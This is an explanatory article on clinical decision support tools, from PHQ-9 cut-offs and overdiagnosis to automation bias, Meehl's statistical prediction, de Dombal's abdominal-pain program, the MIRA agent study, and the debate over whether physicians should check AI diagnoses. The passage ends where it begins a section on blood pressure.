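# Clinical decision support: how tools shape diagnoses and how far clinicians defer to them

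## What decision support tools do and how a diagnosis is defined

Clinical decision support refers to tools that give a clinician advice about a particular patient, such as a paper chart, a warning in the electronic health record or an AI system that answers typed questions. These tools apply stored medical knowledge to facts about the patient and produce a score, an alert, a suggested diagnosis or a recommended treatment. Liu, Wyatt and Altman (2006), in *Decision tools in health care*, argued that paper and computer tools belong in one class because clinicians use both for the same purpose and researchers can test both by the same methods. Under their definition, a laboratory result alone is not a decision tool, but printing an asterisk beside it to mark it as abnormal makes it one, because the asterisk adds medical knowledge about what the number means.

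*Definitions and Uses*, by Douthit, Richesson and colleagues, quotes a broader definition from the US government's health IT office. That definition also covers documentation templates, reference material and order sets (prepared bundles of tests and prescriptions for a given problem).

Researchers and clinicians disagree about whether decision support tools change which conditions doctors recognise and treat, and whether clinicians follow the tools' advice when they should not. The two questions are linked because every diagnostic tool contains a rule about who has a condition. A bad rule does limited damage if clinicians check each output against the patient, but if they accept the output unchecked, the rule becomes the working definition of the condition wherever hospitals install the tool.

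### The main kinds of tool

Questionnaires are the simplest decision support tools. The PHQ-9 (Patient Health Questionnaire-9) has nine questions about mood, sleep, energy and similar matters, and the answers produce one score for the severity of depressive symptoms. Risk equations rely mostly on measurements. The Framingham risk score combines age, blood pressure, cholesterol, smoking and a few other facts to estimate a person's chance of developing heart disease, usually over ten years. Bittencourt (2025), in *Você Vai Avisá-los Quando Estiverem Errados?*, counts it among cardiology's early decision aids. Alerts appear in the electronic record when a rule is met, such as when a doctor prescribes penicillin to a patient whose chart lists an allergy to it. Douthit and colleagues note that clinicians ignore or dismiss a large share of alerts, often because they are not specific enough to act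 on.

Image readers are programs that mark suspicious areas on a scan or grade it; breast screening has used them for decades. Large language models, AI systems that learn from text and answer questions in ordinary language, are the newest type of tool. OpenEvidence, a US product for clinicians, is the best-known medical example. A doctor types a question about a case, and the default model answers in under five seconds, according to TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models*; a slower model spends about five minutes on a full report for complex cases.

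An ambient AI scribe listens to the consultation and drafts the clinical note. A scribe that only writes down what it hears gives no advice, so it doesn't meet the definition that Liu and colleagues proposed, but one that also proposes diagnosis codes does.

Use of AI tools has grown quickly. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covered 1,692 US physicians in January and February. Of those who answered the question, 72% had at least one AI application in their practice, up from 48% in 2024. The survey's headline figure of 81% also includes the 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. Most of the use is for tasks other than diagnosis. In the survey, 39% used AI to summarise research and standards of care and 28% to document billing codes, charts or visit notes, while 17% used it for assistive diagnosis, up from 12% in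 2024. In a poll of 3,151 US physicians by the doctors' network Doximity, reported in TechTarget's *Survey*, 29% used AI for voice-based documentation.

Usage logs also show rapid adoption. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes an October 2026 *JAMA* paper in which OpenEvidence's monthly active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Diagnosis accounted for 13.9% of queries. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* notes that three of the paper's authors work for OpenEvidence, although the company did not fund the work.

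The share is lower worldwide. Business Standard's *Clinicians embrace AI tools, but hospitals lag on training, governance* reports a survey by the publisher Elsevier in which 49% of 2,757 doctors and nurses used an AI tool for work. Only 37% called such tools trustworthy, and in the US only 19% did. Clinicians' opinions about AI in general are weak evidence of how often they follow wrong suggestions in practice, so the evidence on deference comes mainly from experiments.

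### One patient, from questionnaire to prescription

Anna, an invented patient, is 54 and sees her family doctor because she is always tired. The clinic asks her to fill in the PHQ-9. Each of its nine items asks how often a symptom has bothered her over the past two weeks, from 0 for "not at all" to 3 for "nearly every day", so the total runs from 0 to 27. Anna scores 9 because she sleeps badly and feels tired nearly every day (3 points each), has trouble concentrating on more than half the days (2) and has felt down on several days (1).

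The questionnaire's designers have already made several choices for her. They matched the items to the nine criteria for a major depressive episode in the DSM, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, set a two-week window, and gave every item equal weight, so a run of bad nights adds as much to the total as persistent low mood. Eight of Anna's nine points come from problems with sleep, tiredness and concentration, which a thyroid disorder or sleep apnoea could also explain. *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool* (Köse, Petzold and colleagues, 2025) notes that a self-report score cannot separate depression from other causes of the same symptoms.

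The next step is to set a threshold for the score. *Clinical association between current depressive symptoms and odds ratio product* lists the usual bands as 5 for mild symptoms, 10 for moderate, 15 for moderately severe and 20 for severe, with 10 as the common cut-off for a positive screen. Anna screens negative at that cut-off, and the visit moves on to her thyroid, but she would screen positive at a cut-off of 8. In *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) report that 10 works best when researchers determine who is depressed with a semi-structured interview, which leaves room for clinical judgement, and 8 works best when they use a fully scripted interview that lay staff can administer. Whoever sets the threshold is therefore also choosing, perhaps unknowingly, which interview defines depression.

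Suppose Anna's clinic runs software with the threshold at 8, and a flag appears in her record. Someone at the software company decided whether the flag reads "positive for depression" or "further assessment advised". The doctor should now interview her, because a positive screen is not a diagnosis. Under the DSM rule, a diagnosis requires at least five of the nine symptoms nearly every day for two weeks, including low mood or loss of interest, as well as real distress or impairment. Anna does not meet these criteria. But the visit is short, the software has already filled in "depressive episode" as the suggested diagnosis, and the doctor accepts it.

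An insurer won't pay until the diagnosis has a billing code, and the record system offers a list of codes. The system's designer chose which codes come first and whether "fatigue" is as easy to reach as "depression". Choosing the depression code opens an order set in which the hospital's committee has preselected an antidepressant. Anna leaves with a prescription. Her chart now lists depression, which the next doctor will read as part of her medical history. The chart will also count as a case of depression when a prediction model is trained on such charts.

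### Missed cases and false alarms

*Utility and limitations of PHQ-9 in a clinic specializing in psychiatric care* compares two ways of scoring the questionnaire in the same 153 patients, 50 of whom had a current major depressive episode. The diagnostic algorithm counts the symptoms the patient has on most days and requires that one of them be low mood or loss of interest. The total-score rule adds up the points and flags anyone with 10 or more.

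| | Diagnostic algorithm | Total of 10 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed, and the tool flags them | 39 | 47 |
| Depressed, and the tool misses them | 11 | 3 |
| Not depressed, but the tool flags them (false positives) | 34 | 52 |
| Not depressed, and the tool does not flag them | 69 | 51 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the tool flags. It is 39 of 50 (78%) for the algorithm and 47 of 50 (94%) for the total score. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the tool does not flag. It is 69 of 103 (67%) for the algorithm and 51 of 103 (50%) for the total score. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition. It is 39 of 73 (53%) for the algorithm and 47 of 99 (47%) for the total score. Using the total score identifies eight more depressed patients but also produces eighteen more false alarms. Which rule is better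 depends on how bad it is to miss a depressed patient and how much harm a false alarm does.

Moving the cut-off on a single score involves the same kind of trade-off. Köse and colleagues counted PHQ-9 scores in a US health survey of 8,301 adults. With a cut-off of 8, 1,205 people screened positive, compared with 788 at a cut-off of 10 and 279 at 15. In earlier diagnostic studies that the paper draws on, average sensitivity falls from 87% at a cut-off of 8 to 52% at 15, while specificity rises from 73% to 94%. The 417 people who scored 8 or 9, as Anna did, screen positive or negative depending only on the cut-off.

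Researchers usually choose the cut-off that maximises the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. The index weights a percentage point of each equally. That is a value judgement, and not obviously the right one, because where a condition is rare, one point of specificity affects many more people than one point of sensitivity. Chance also affects which cut-off looks best. Across the 100 PHQ-9 studies that Levis and colleagues pooled, the "optimal" cut-off ranged from 3 to 18. When they drew 1,000 random samples of 100 people each from the pooled data, the optimum still ranged from 2 to 21, even though every sample came from the same population. With samples of 1,000 people, it ranged from 5 to 11. When a small study recommends a special cut-off for its own kind of patient, the difference may therefore be little more than chance.

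Positive predictive value also depends on how common the condition is among the people tested. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) gives the textbook example of breast screening, where the test has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 1% of women have cancer. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 8 of them test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, 99 also test positive. So 8 of the 107 women who test positive, about 7%, have cancer. Many people, including physicians, guess a figure close to the sensitivity.

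Depression surveys have this problem too. About 9.5% of the adults in the US survey scored 10 or more, and researchers commonly report such a share as the prevalence of depression. Köse and colleagues corrected for false positives and got a central estimate of about 4%, with a plausible range of 0% to 15%.

### Overdiagnosis

A false positive is an error about the patient's present state. For example, a mammogram looks suspicious, but the biopsy finds no cancer. Anna never met the criteria for depression, so her diagnosis was also a false positive, though nobody caught it.

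In overdiagnosis, the patient meets the accepted criteria for a condition that would never have harmed her. *Exploring the uncertainties of early detection results* describes an overdiagnosed cancer as a lesion that fits the pathologist's definition but would not cause symptoms or death within the patient's lifetime. A second biopsy would only confirm the diagnosis. The idea also applies to other conditions that screening finds before symptoms appear, and *Screening and overdiagnosis* names hypertension, diabetes and osteoporosis.

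A table of counts like the one above includes overdiagnosed patients among the tool's successes. A tool's sensitivity and specificity can therefore improve while it produces more overdiagnosis. In *Using Evidence to Combat Overdiagnosis and Overtreatment*, Moynihan, Henry and Moons (2014) similarly criticise test evaluations for usually checking whether a test detects a disease, and seldom whether it detects the disease at a stage that matters to the patient.

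Doctors cannot tell at the time of diagnosis which patients are overdiagnosed, so they treat all of them, and treatment can only harm the overdiagnosed. *Do health professionals know about overdiagnosis in screening* lists the harms as anxiety, trouble with insurance, the side effects of drugs and radiation, and the risks of surgery. Evidence of overdiagnosis comes from comparing groups. At the end of the Mayo Lung Project, a US trial of lung cancer screening, the screened group had 46 more cancers than the comparison group, and some researchers concluded that part of the excess was harmless disease. But Carter (2017), in *Overdiagnosis*, argues that a rise in recorded cases cannot establish overdiagnosis without data on the benefits and harms of the extra diagnoses. More cases may simply mean that doctors are finding people they used to miss.

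### Automation bias and the measurement of reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without checking it enough, even when other evidence contradicts it. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* traces the term to aviation research. It covers two kinds of error.

A commission error is acting on wrong advice. Machines that record the heart's electrical activity often print a suggested reading, and *Black Box Warning* cites a study of printouts that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and in 10% the patients received rhythm drugs and blood thinners they did not need.

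An omission error is failing to act because the tool gave no prompt. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors when the software failed to raise an alert than when they had no decision support. They apparently took the missing alert to mean that the prescription was safe.

Counting how often clinicians agree with a tool does not measure either problem. A clinician who agrees with a correct tool may have worked out the answer alone, and one who agrees with a wrong tool may have been about to make the same mistake. von Felten and colleagues, following an earlier scheme, therefore record the person's answer before the advice and again after it, and look only at cases where one was right and the other wrong. Four invented heart tracings show the possibilities:

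| Tracing | True rhythm | Clinician's first reading | Tool's reading | Clinician's final reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Normal | Normal | Fibrillation | Normal |
| B | Normal | Normal | Fibrillation | Fibrillation |
| C | Fibrillation | Normal | Fibrillation | Fibrillation |
| D | Normal | Fibrillation | Normal | Fibrillation |

On tracings A and B, the clinician was right and the tool was wrong. The clinician kept the right answer on one of the two, so resistance to wrong advice (which some papers call relative self-reliance) is 50%. On C and D, the clinician was wrong and the tool was right. The clinician switched to the tool's answer on one of the two, so acceptance of correct advice (relative AI reliance) is also 50%. Accuracy alone can't distinguish this clinician from a colleague who always followed the tool (100% acceptance, 0% resistance) or one who always ignored it (0% acceptance,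 100% resistance), because all three would get two tracings out of four right.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, applied the two measures to 46 physicians, who answered dermatology questions alone and then with advice from a language model. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Acceptance of correct advice was 64.3% and resistance to wrong advice was 64.6%. Physicians were therefore far from deferring blindly, but they abandoned a correct answer in about a third of the cases where the tool contradicted it with a wrong one. The resistance figure is based on 48 of 736 decisions, and its margin of error runs from 51% to 78%. When a tool is usually right, there are few cases of wrong advice to study. Both measures also require a recorded first opinion, and in ordinary practice clinicians often see the tool's output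 before forming one.

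## The case for formal tools and for following their advice

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of making predictions about people. In the clinical method, a professional considers the facts about a person and forms a judgement. In the statistical method, someone enters the facts into a formula or table based on earlier cases. Meehl found about 20 studies that had compared the two methods on questions such as whether a prisoner would break parole or a psychiatric patient would recover. Grove and Meehl reviewed these studies again four decades later in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. They concluded that the statistical method had done as well or better in every study, including one that Meehl had originally counted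 in the clinicians' favour.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies comparing professionals' predictions with those of formulas. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64 studies, the two methods were about equal in another 64, and the professionals were more accurate in 8. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. Depending on the analysis, the formula was substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies and the clinicians in 6% to 16%. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which covers 67 studies of mental health practitioners, also found formulas modestly more accurate.

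Ties are therefore about as common as wins for the formula. Supporters of formal tools reply that a tie is still a good reason to use the formula, because it costs less than an expert and always gives the same answer for the same facts.

Meehl saw a use for clinicians as well as formulas. Grove and Lloyd, in *Meehl's contribution to clinical versus statistical prediction*, single out his distinction between gathering information and combining it. A doctor may be the only one who can notice that a patient is frightened or confused, but a formula may make better use of that observation once it is recorded. Meehl also allowed for rare facts that no formula includes. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. But Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl argued in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment*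 (1989) that clinicians who are free to make such exceptions make so many that they usually lose accuracy overall.

### A computer in the surgical ward

Much of that evidence comes from psychology. The best-known early test in a hospital is *Computer-aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (1972), by the surgeon Tim de Dombal and colleagues in Leeds, England. Staff recorded the history and examination findings of 304 patients with sudden abdominal pain in a standard form. They entered these into a computer, which returned a probability for each of several possible causes, such as appendicitis or a perforated ulcer. The computer's leading diagnosis matched the final diagnosis in 91.8% of cases, compared with 79.6% for the most senior doctor to see the patient.

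The program used Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 25% of such patients have appendicitis and the rest have pain that will pass without treatment. Pain that has moved to the lower right of the abdomen occurs in 70% of the appendicitis patients and 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 patients, 175 have the symptom and appendicitis, and 75 have the symptom without appendicitis. A patient with the symptom therefore has a 70% chance of appendicitis (175 out of 250). The program repeated this step for each finding, using frequencies from earlier patients.

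Unlike many recent AI studies, this one tested the program prospectively in a working hospital, with results available while the patients were still under care. But the frequencies came from the same region as the patients, and the program later did less well in some other hospitals. The authors expected it to help in practice in only a small percentage of cases.

### Consistency and missed conditions

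Formal rules may also help when nobody knows the right answer, because they make clinicians agree with each other. If two psychiatrists see the same patient and one diagnoses schizophrenia and the other depression, at least one of them is probably wrong, and the patient's treatment depends on which psychiatrist is on duty.

Psychiatry had this problem before 1980. The second edition of the DSM (DSM-II) described most conditions in a few sentences. It defined depressive neurosis as an excessive reaction of depression to an inner conflict or an event such as a loss, and left each psychiatrist to decide what counted as excessive. When Robert Spitzer and Joseph Fleiss reviewed studies of diagnostic agreement in 1974, they found it satisfactory for only three broad categories: intellectual disability, organic brain syndrome and alcoholism.

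Spitzer then led work on the third edition, DSM-III (1980), which gave explicit criteria for most conditions. Its criteria for a major depressive episode required a minimum number of listed symptoms over at least two weeks, an early version of the rule that Anna did not meet.

Researchers measure agreement with a statistic called kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce. If two doctors each diagnose depression in half of their patients, they would agree half the time by guessing. If they agree on 80% of patients, that is 30 of the 50 percentage points available above chance, so kappa is 0.6. In field trials with 281 adults, Spitzer and colleagues reported an overall kappa for the main psychiatric diagnoses of 0.78 when two clinicians attended the same interview and 0.66 when they interviewed the patient separately. The second figure is closer to ordinary practice,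 since two doctors rarely hear the same interview. Stuart Kirk and Herb Kutchins, in *The Selling of DSM* (1992), argued that the trials were loosely controlled and that the improvement over earlier manuals was smaller than its promoters suggested.

Clinicians can also agree on a wrong diagnosis, since two who apply the same bad rule will make the same mistake. Supporters of explicit criteria answer that researchers can at least find a mistake in a written rule and correct it for everyone, while a clinician's private habits of judgement are hard to inspect.

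A rule that runs automatically can also find patients whom busy clinicians overlook. *The computerized algorithm for renal assessment improves diagnostic accuracy of renal impairment* compares how well an algorithm and attending clinicians identified acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of function, and chronic kidney disease in 1,551 hospital patients. The algorithm was right about both conditions in 92.3% of patients, compared with 39.3% for the clinicians, and wrong about both in 0.7%, compared with 8.8%. Guidelines define these conditions largely by laboratory measurements, and a computer can check every result against the definition, which helps explain the large gap. The clinicians may also have recognised a problem without recording the exact diagnosis. Still, a patient whose chart omits kidney disease may receive a drug or a dose that harms the kidneys further.

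A tool that detects a condition helps only if clinicians act on the finding. *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors*, a systematic review, covers a computer system that improved the detection of hidden psychiatric illness, but physicians did not reliably diagnose or treat the patients it identified. Such a result gives people who favour formal tools reason to worry that clinicians defer too little.

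### When deferring is right

Simple probability shows when a clinician should defer to a tool. Suppose that each gives a yes-or-no answer about a condition, the tool with accuracy *a* and the clinician with accuracy *c*. Suppose too that their errors are independent, so the clinician is no more likely to be wrong when the tool is wrong than when it is right.

With only two possible answers, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree. The tool is right and the clinician wrong with probability *a*(1 − *c*). The clinician is right and the tool wrong with probability *c*(1 − *a*). The chance that the tool is right when they disagree is therefore

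*a*(1 − *c*) / [*a*(1 − *c*) + *c*(1 − *a*)].

If the tool is right 90% of the time and the clinician 80%, 1,000 patients divide up as follows:

| | Clinician right | Clinician wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tool right | 720 | 180 |
| Tool wrong | 80 | 20 |

The tool and the clinician disagree about 260 patients, and the tool is right in 180 of those cases (69%). A clinician who knows nothing else about a disagreement should follow the tool. The same holds whenever the tool is more accurate than the clinician.

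If the tool's accuracy falls to 60% in some group of patients, the clinician does better not to defer to it. In 1,000 such patients, the tool is right and the clinician wrong about 120 times, while the reverse happens about 320 times, so the tool is right in only 27% of disagreements. A clinician who keeps following it will be right 60% of the time instead of 80%. Whether to follow the tool therefore depends on its accuracy for patients like the one being treated, but a clinician often knows only its average accuracy.

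A clinician can do better than either policy by overruling the tool selectively, but only if she has some skill at spotting its errors. In the table, always following the tool gives 900 right answers. Suppose the clinician wrongly rejects 10% of the 180 correct answers that contradict her own, and so loses 18 right answers. She must then catch more than 18 of the tool's 80 correctable errors to do better than always following it. The physicians in the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues accepted about 64% of correct advice and resisted about 65% of wrong advice. At those rates, she would reject about 64 correct answers and correct about 52 errors. She would be right about just under 890 patients, which is far better than her own 800 and slightly worse than the tool's 900.

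If the tool is more accurate overall, it is right in most disagreements even if its errors and the clinician's are not independent. Tools and clinicians probably find many of the same cases hard, which leaves fewer disagreements. If both were right for 780 patients instead of 720, only the tool would be right for 120 and only the clinician for 20, so the tool would be right in 86% of disagreements.

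A much bigger problem is that the formula treats "yes" and "no" alike. Suppose a condition affects 1% of patients, and the tool correctly classifies 90% of both sick and healthy people, while the clinician correctly classifies 80%. The tool is still right in 69% of disagreements overall. But in 100,000 patients, the tool will flag 8,100 people whom the clinician thinks are healthy, and only 180 of them, about 2%, will have the condition. When the clinician suspects the condition and the tool does not flag it, the tool is right more than 99% of the time. A clinician who applies the 69% figure to both kinds of disagreement will accept thousands of false alarms.

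The formula also leaves out the consequences of each error. A 2% chance of a dangerous disease may justify a blood test but not an operation. Real diagnosis usually involves more than two possibilities, so the clinician and the tool can both be wrong in different ways. A clinician may also have information about the patient that the tool lacks, or good reason to be unusually confident. Meehl's broken leg is an example, though his followers warned that such cases are rarer than clinicians think.

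### The argument against a human check

The most ambitious recent argument for following these tools' advice is an August 2026 essay in *JAMA*, the American Medical Association's journal, by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), they argue that large language models are already better than physicians at gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatments and managing some chronic diseases. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some, perhaps many, clinical workflows by 2030.

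Their more controversial claim is that a physician who checks a superior AI will make its results worse. Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, reports Emanuel's explanation that doctors who correct an AI that is right 99.9% of the time can introduce errors, and that their corrections are more likely to be mistakes as the AI improves. If a clinician is right 80% of the time, the formula gives them a 0.4% chance of being right when they disagree with that AI. The authors also cite a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which adding a human lowered performance on tasks where AI alone was better. They attribute the loss partly to distrust of algorithms, which is strongest among experts, and partly to doctors losing skills they no longer practise.

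The supporting comparisons favour AI by wide margins, though some put the physicians at a disadvantage. OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, compared with 15.9% for 20 internists who reviewed 302 of them. Microsoft's diagnostic system solved about four times as many of 56 difficult cases as physicians who had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet. A randomised trial with real diabetes patients provides stronger evidence. Patients reached their best insulin dose in a median of 15 days when a voice-based AI adjusted it, against more than 56 days under standard care. Adjusting insulin is a narrow task with a measurable target and frequent feedback, so success at it is little evidence that AI can diagnose an unexplained fever.

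The authors acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulations, that a few recent studies found physicians equal or better, and that language models remain unpredictable under adversarial testing. Two authors also have a financial interest in the conclusion. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an online clinic that uses AI, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI.

John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association (AMA), rejected the essay's conclusion. *American Medical Association Fires Back* (Landymore, 2026) reports his objection that some of the studies were simulations instead of blinded experiments. Whyte also pointed to a February 2026 *Nature* article that found most patients had trouble getting the expertise they needed from AI chatbots. That finding bears on whether AI can take a history from a real patient without help, but it does not show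 that a physician improves the AI's diagnosis once the facts have been gathered.

Whyte made a different argument in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), saying that performing a diagnostic test is not in itself the practice of medicine. A framework the AMA published that month similarly holds physicians responsible for weighing risks against each patient's preferences and goals. That is a good reason to keep physicians involved in choosing treatment. But Emanuel and colleagues limited their claim to cognitive tasks, and a patient who wants to discuss the options with a human can still want the more accurate diagnosis.

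According to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*, Emanuel answers the objection about evidence by pointing out that ChatGPT is less than four years old and that the essay is a forecast about the next four years. Robert Wachter, who heads the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, took a middle position. He thinks that combining humans and machines works, but accepts that the human sometimes makes the result worse.

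The AMA has since moved closer to a common test but still defends physicians' right to refuse AI advice. Kallur, in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, quotes the AMA's October 2026 principle that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence" and that oversight can change as the evidence does. In November, AMA delegates voted to seek laws protecting physicians from liability when they decline an AI tool's recommendation, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. The AMA and Emanuel still disagree, largely about how much evidence is enough and whether simulations can supply it.

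### MIRA in a simulated emergency department

*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, *Nature*, June 2026) describes one of the most detailed of those simulations. The researchers built MIRA, an AI agent that works inside a simulated health record. MIRA questions a patient by text, orders tests, reads the results, makes a diagnosis and prescribes treatment. A second AI system plays the patient and draws its answers from the history in a real patient's notes. The 574 cases came from a Boston hospital and covered eight conditions, including appendicitis, pneumonia and pancreatic cancer.

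MIRA correctly diagnosed 87.8% of 311 cases. Four board-certified physicians working on the same cases in the same interface were right in 78.1%, and a group of mostly junior doctors in 71.1%. The reported accuracy figures and significance test imply that MIRA alone was right in 48 cases, the board-certified physician alone in 18, and neither in 20. So when only one of them was right, it was MIRA 73% of the time. The deference formula, which assumes independent errors, predicts 67%. The difference arises because MIRA and the physicians tended to fail on the same cases.

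MIRA's accuracy on the full set ranged from 98.6% for appendicitis to 72.4% for pneumonia. In a separate test of whether to admit 80 patients with pneumonia or a blood clot in the lung, it admitted every patient who needed hospital care, but also 30% of the clot patients who could have gone home. When the researchers changed the patient's recorded sex in 80 cases, accuracy fell by 10 percentage points, although the drop was not statistically significant after they corrected for testing several such changes.

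The design probably made the physicians look worse than they are in practice. They ordered 28% of the blood tests that the Boston doctors had ordered, compared with 51% for MIRA, perhaps because they had to select each test individually in an unfamiliar system. The researchers also kept only patients whose emergency department diagnosis matched the diagnosis at discharge. The Boston doctors had therefore diagnosed every case correctly in the emergency department, so the study cannot show whether MIRA would catch cases that such doctors miss. The simulated patients may have been more coherent than real people in pain.

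In other respects, the study probably understates what AI can do now. The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* points out that MIRA runs on base models that were already outdated when the paper appeared, and a newer model in the same system might widen the gap. Ferber and colleagues nonetheless recommend that agents like MIRA assist physicians, who would approve the agents' proposals. Emanuel and his co-authors expect that arrangement to reduce accuracy once the AI is reliably better than the physician who checks it.

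## The case that tools remake the conditions they measure

Emanuel and the AMA disagree about whether a doctor should check an AI's diagnosis, but both assume that the patient already has a condition for the doctor or the AI to identify. Some historians, sociologists and philosophers of medicine argue that a tool can also change what counts as a condition, what doctors write down about it and how people behave once they have the diagnosis. If they are right, an accuracy figure can overstate how well a tool performs, because the tool may have helped to set the standard that researchers test it against.

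Williams, Gabe and Davis (2008) trace part of this criticism to the social critic Ivan Illich, who argued in the 1970s that consuming medical products was helping to create a "morbid society". Later writers made claims about particular tools and drugs, and these narrower claims are easier to check.

### How tools and hospitals change to fit each other

The Dutch physician and sociologist Marc Berg studied three tools for his book *Rationalizing Medical Work* (1997): ACORN, a program for patients with chest pain; de Dombal's program for abdominal pain; and a treatment protocol for breast cancer. Berg watched staff use them, as Hersh (1998) points out in a piece also titled *Rationalizing Medical Work*. Most earlier research had asked whether such tools were accurate or whether doctors accepted them.

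In Berg's account, staff change their work until a decision support tool can function, and designers change the tool until staff can use it. He objected that both sides of the debate at the time treated medical practice as fixed. According to *Doctor's little helpers* (Willems, 1999), supporters said that doctors had always reasoned with probabilities and that computers simply did it better, while opponents said that no program could capture medical practice.

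ACORN, a program built in London in 1984, was meant to let nurses decide whether a patient with chest pain needed intensive care, so doctors had to leave more to nurses than they were used to. The program changed too. An early version advised whether to record an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, but staff recorded one for every patient regardless, so the designers removed that step. They also had to drop causes of chest pain outside the heart from the program, which ended up in an archive.

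The breast cancer protocol set rules for several hospitals testing a new combination of drugs, which negotiated over who could take part, including how many lymph nodes the cancer had to have reached. Spinuzzi (2005), in *Reading :: Rationalizing Medical Work*, quotes Berg's conclusion that the protocol favoured predictable measurements. In doing so, it redefined who was eligible for a bone-marrow transplant, and therefore what counted as "potentially curable disseminated breast cancer". Of two women with nearly the same disease, one could be classed as potentially curable and the other not. Later randomised trials found that high-dose chemotherapy with a transplant did little or nothing to prolong survival compared with standard chemotherapy, so a patient could fit the category without being curable in the way its name implied.

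Willems thinks the protocol is a poor example, because research protocols exist to make doctors take the same decisions. Willems also objects to Berg's claim that tools change medical practice "beyond recognition". A family doctor who starts managing diabetes by a computerised guideline may be doing much the same work more tidily, and Berg's account hardly allows for such small changes. His account also makes success hard to judge, because if the goals change along with the tool, nobody can say whether it achieved what its designers wanted.

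Hersh describes Berg as middle-of-the-road and says he saw a role for the tools where they fitted the work and allowed for local differences. Monteiro, in *Rationalizing medical work*, likewise reads the book as a practical inquiry into who gains and loses what by standardising. Berg advised judging each tool by the changes it brings, and choosing those changes deliberately when designing it.

### What de Dombal's program required

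De Dombal's program shows how much work can go into making patients suitable for a formula. Staff first had to decide which patients it covered. Wilson, Wilson and colleagues (1977), in *Diagnosis of acute abdominal pain in the accident and emergency department*, began with 1,537 patients who came to the Leeds emergency department with "acute abdominal pain". They excluded 341 (22%) whose pain had lasted more than a week, was incidental to another identifiable condition or had gone by the time they attended. The computer assessed the other 1,196.

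The team also had to standardise the words that doctors used. Hasman explains in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain* that they tested whether clinicians interpreted each item the same way, dropped the items that clinicians read very differently, and wrote precise definitions for the rest. This is difficult, as one of Berg's interviews shows. The interviewee complained that nobody agreed on what a test result should be, and asked whether it should be a figure, such as the angle between the patient's leg and the table.

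The standard form that doctors filled in for the computer seemed to improve their own diagnoses too, probably because it led them to collect more of the relevant facts. Berg saw such forms as one of the main ways a tool reshapes practice, since doctors who fill them in supply the required data almost automatically. In his view, "hard" data are those that people have produced under this kind of discipline. Designers leave out what doesn't fit and tend to call it soft or subjective.

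The program covered only seven diagnoses, so a clinician first had to decide whether it suited the patient. Doctors outside Leeds understood some of the terms differently, which Hasman warns could make the program dangerous. Referral habits also differed, which changed how common each disease was among the patients and therefore the starting probabilities. Other hospitals had to train their staff before they could use the program well.

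A later European project took this standardisation much further. More than 450 clinicians and scientists in 19 countries took part, according to CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects. They agreed on which facts to collect, what each term meant and what criteria defined each disease. They then translated the form into most major European languages and collected about 15,000 cases.

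This is good evidence that a tool can change medical practice, but not that the change was harmful. Hospitals in the project reported 40% fewer unnecessary operations and half as many perforations among patients with appendicitis. They compared these results with their own earlier ones or with national figures, not with randomly chosen hospitals, so other improvements in care may explain part of the gain. A surgeon can also look at the appendix during an operation, whatever is written on the form, so the program changed how doctors recognised appendicitis much more than it changed what appendicitis is.

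The program may have had more influence on another of its diagnoses, "non-specific abdominal pain", which is the label for pain that has no identified cause and usually passes without treatment. *How does computer-aided diagnosis improve the management of acute abdominal pain?* (Wellwood, Johannessen and Spiegelhalter, 1992) analysed 5,193 patients at one hospital and found that the main benefit of the forms and computer was accurate early diagnosis of this kind of pain. By listing it beside appendicitis, the program turned what might have been a failure to find a cause into a diagnosis that a doctor could make early. That seems to have helped patients, because a doctor who is confident of the diagnosis can avoid an operation.

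### Diuril and high blood pressure

The physician and historian Jeremy Greene argues in *Prescribing by numbers* (2007) that drugs and chronic disease categories define one another, and that medicine increasingly diagnoses disease from a number instead of symptoms. High blood pressure is his fullest example.

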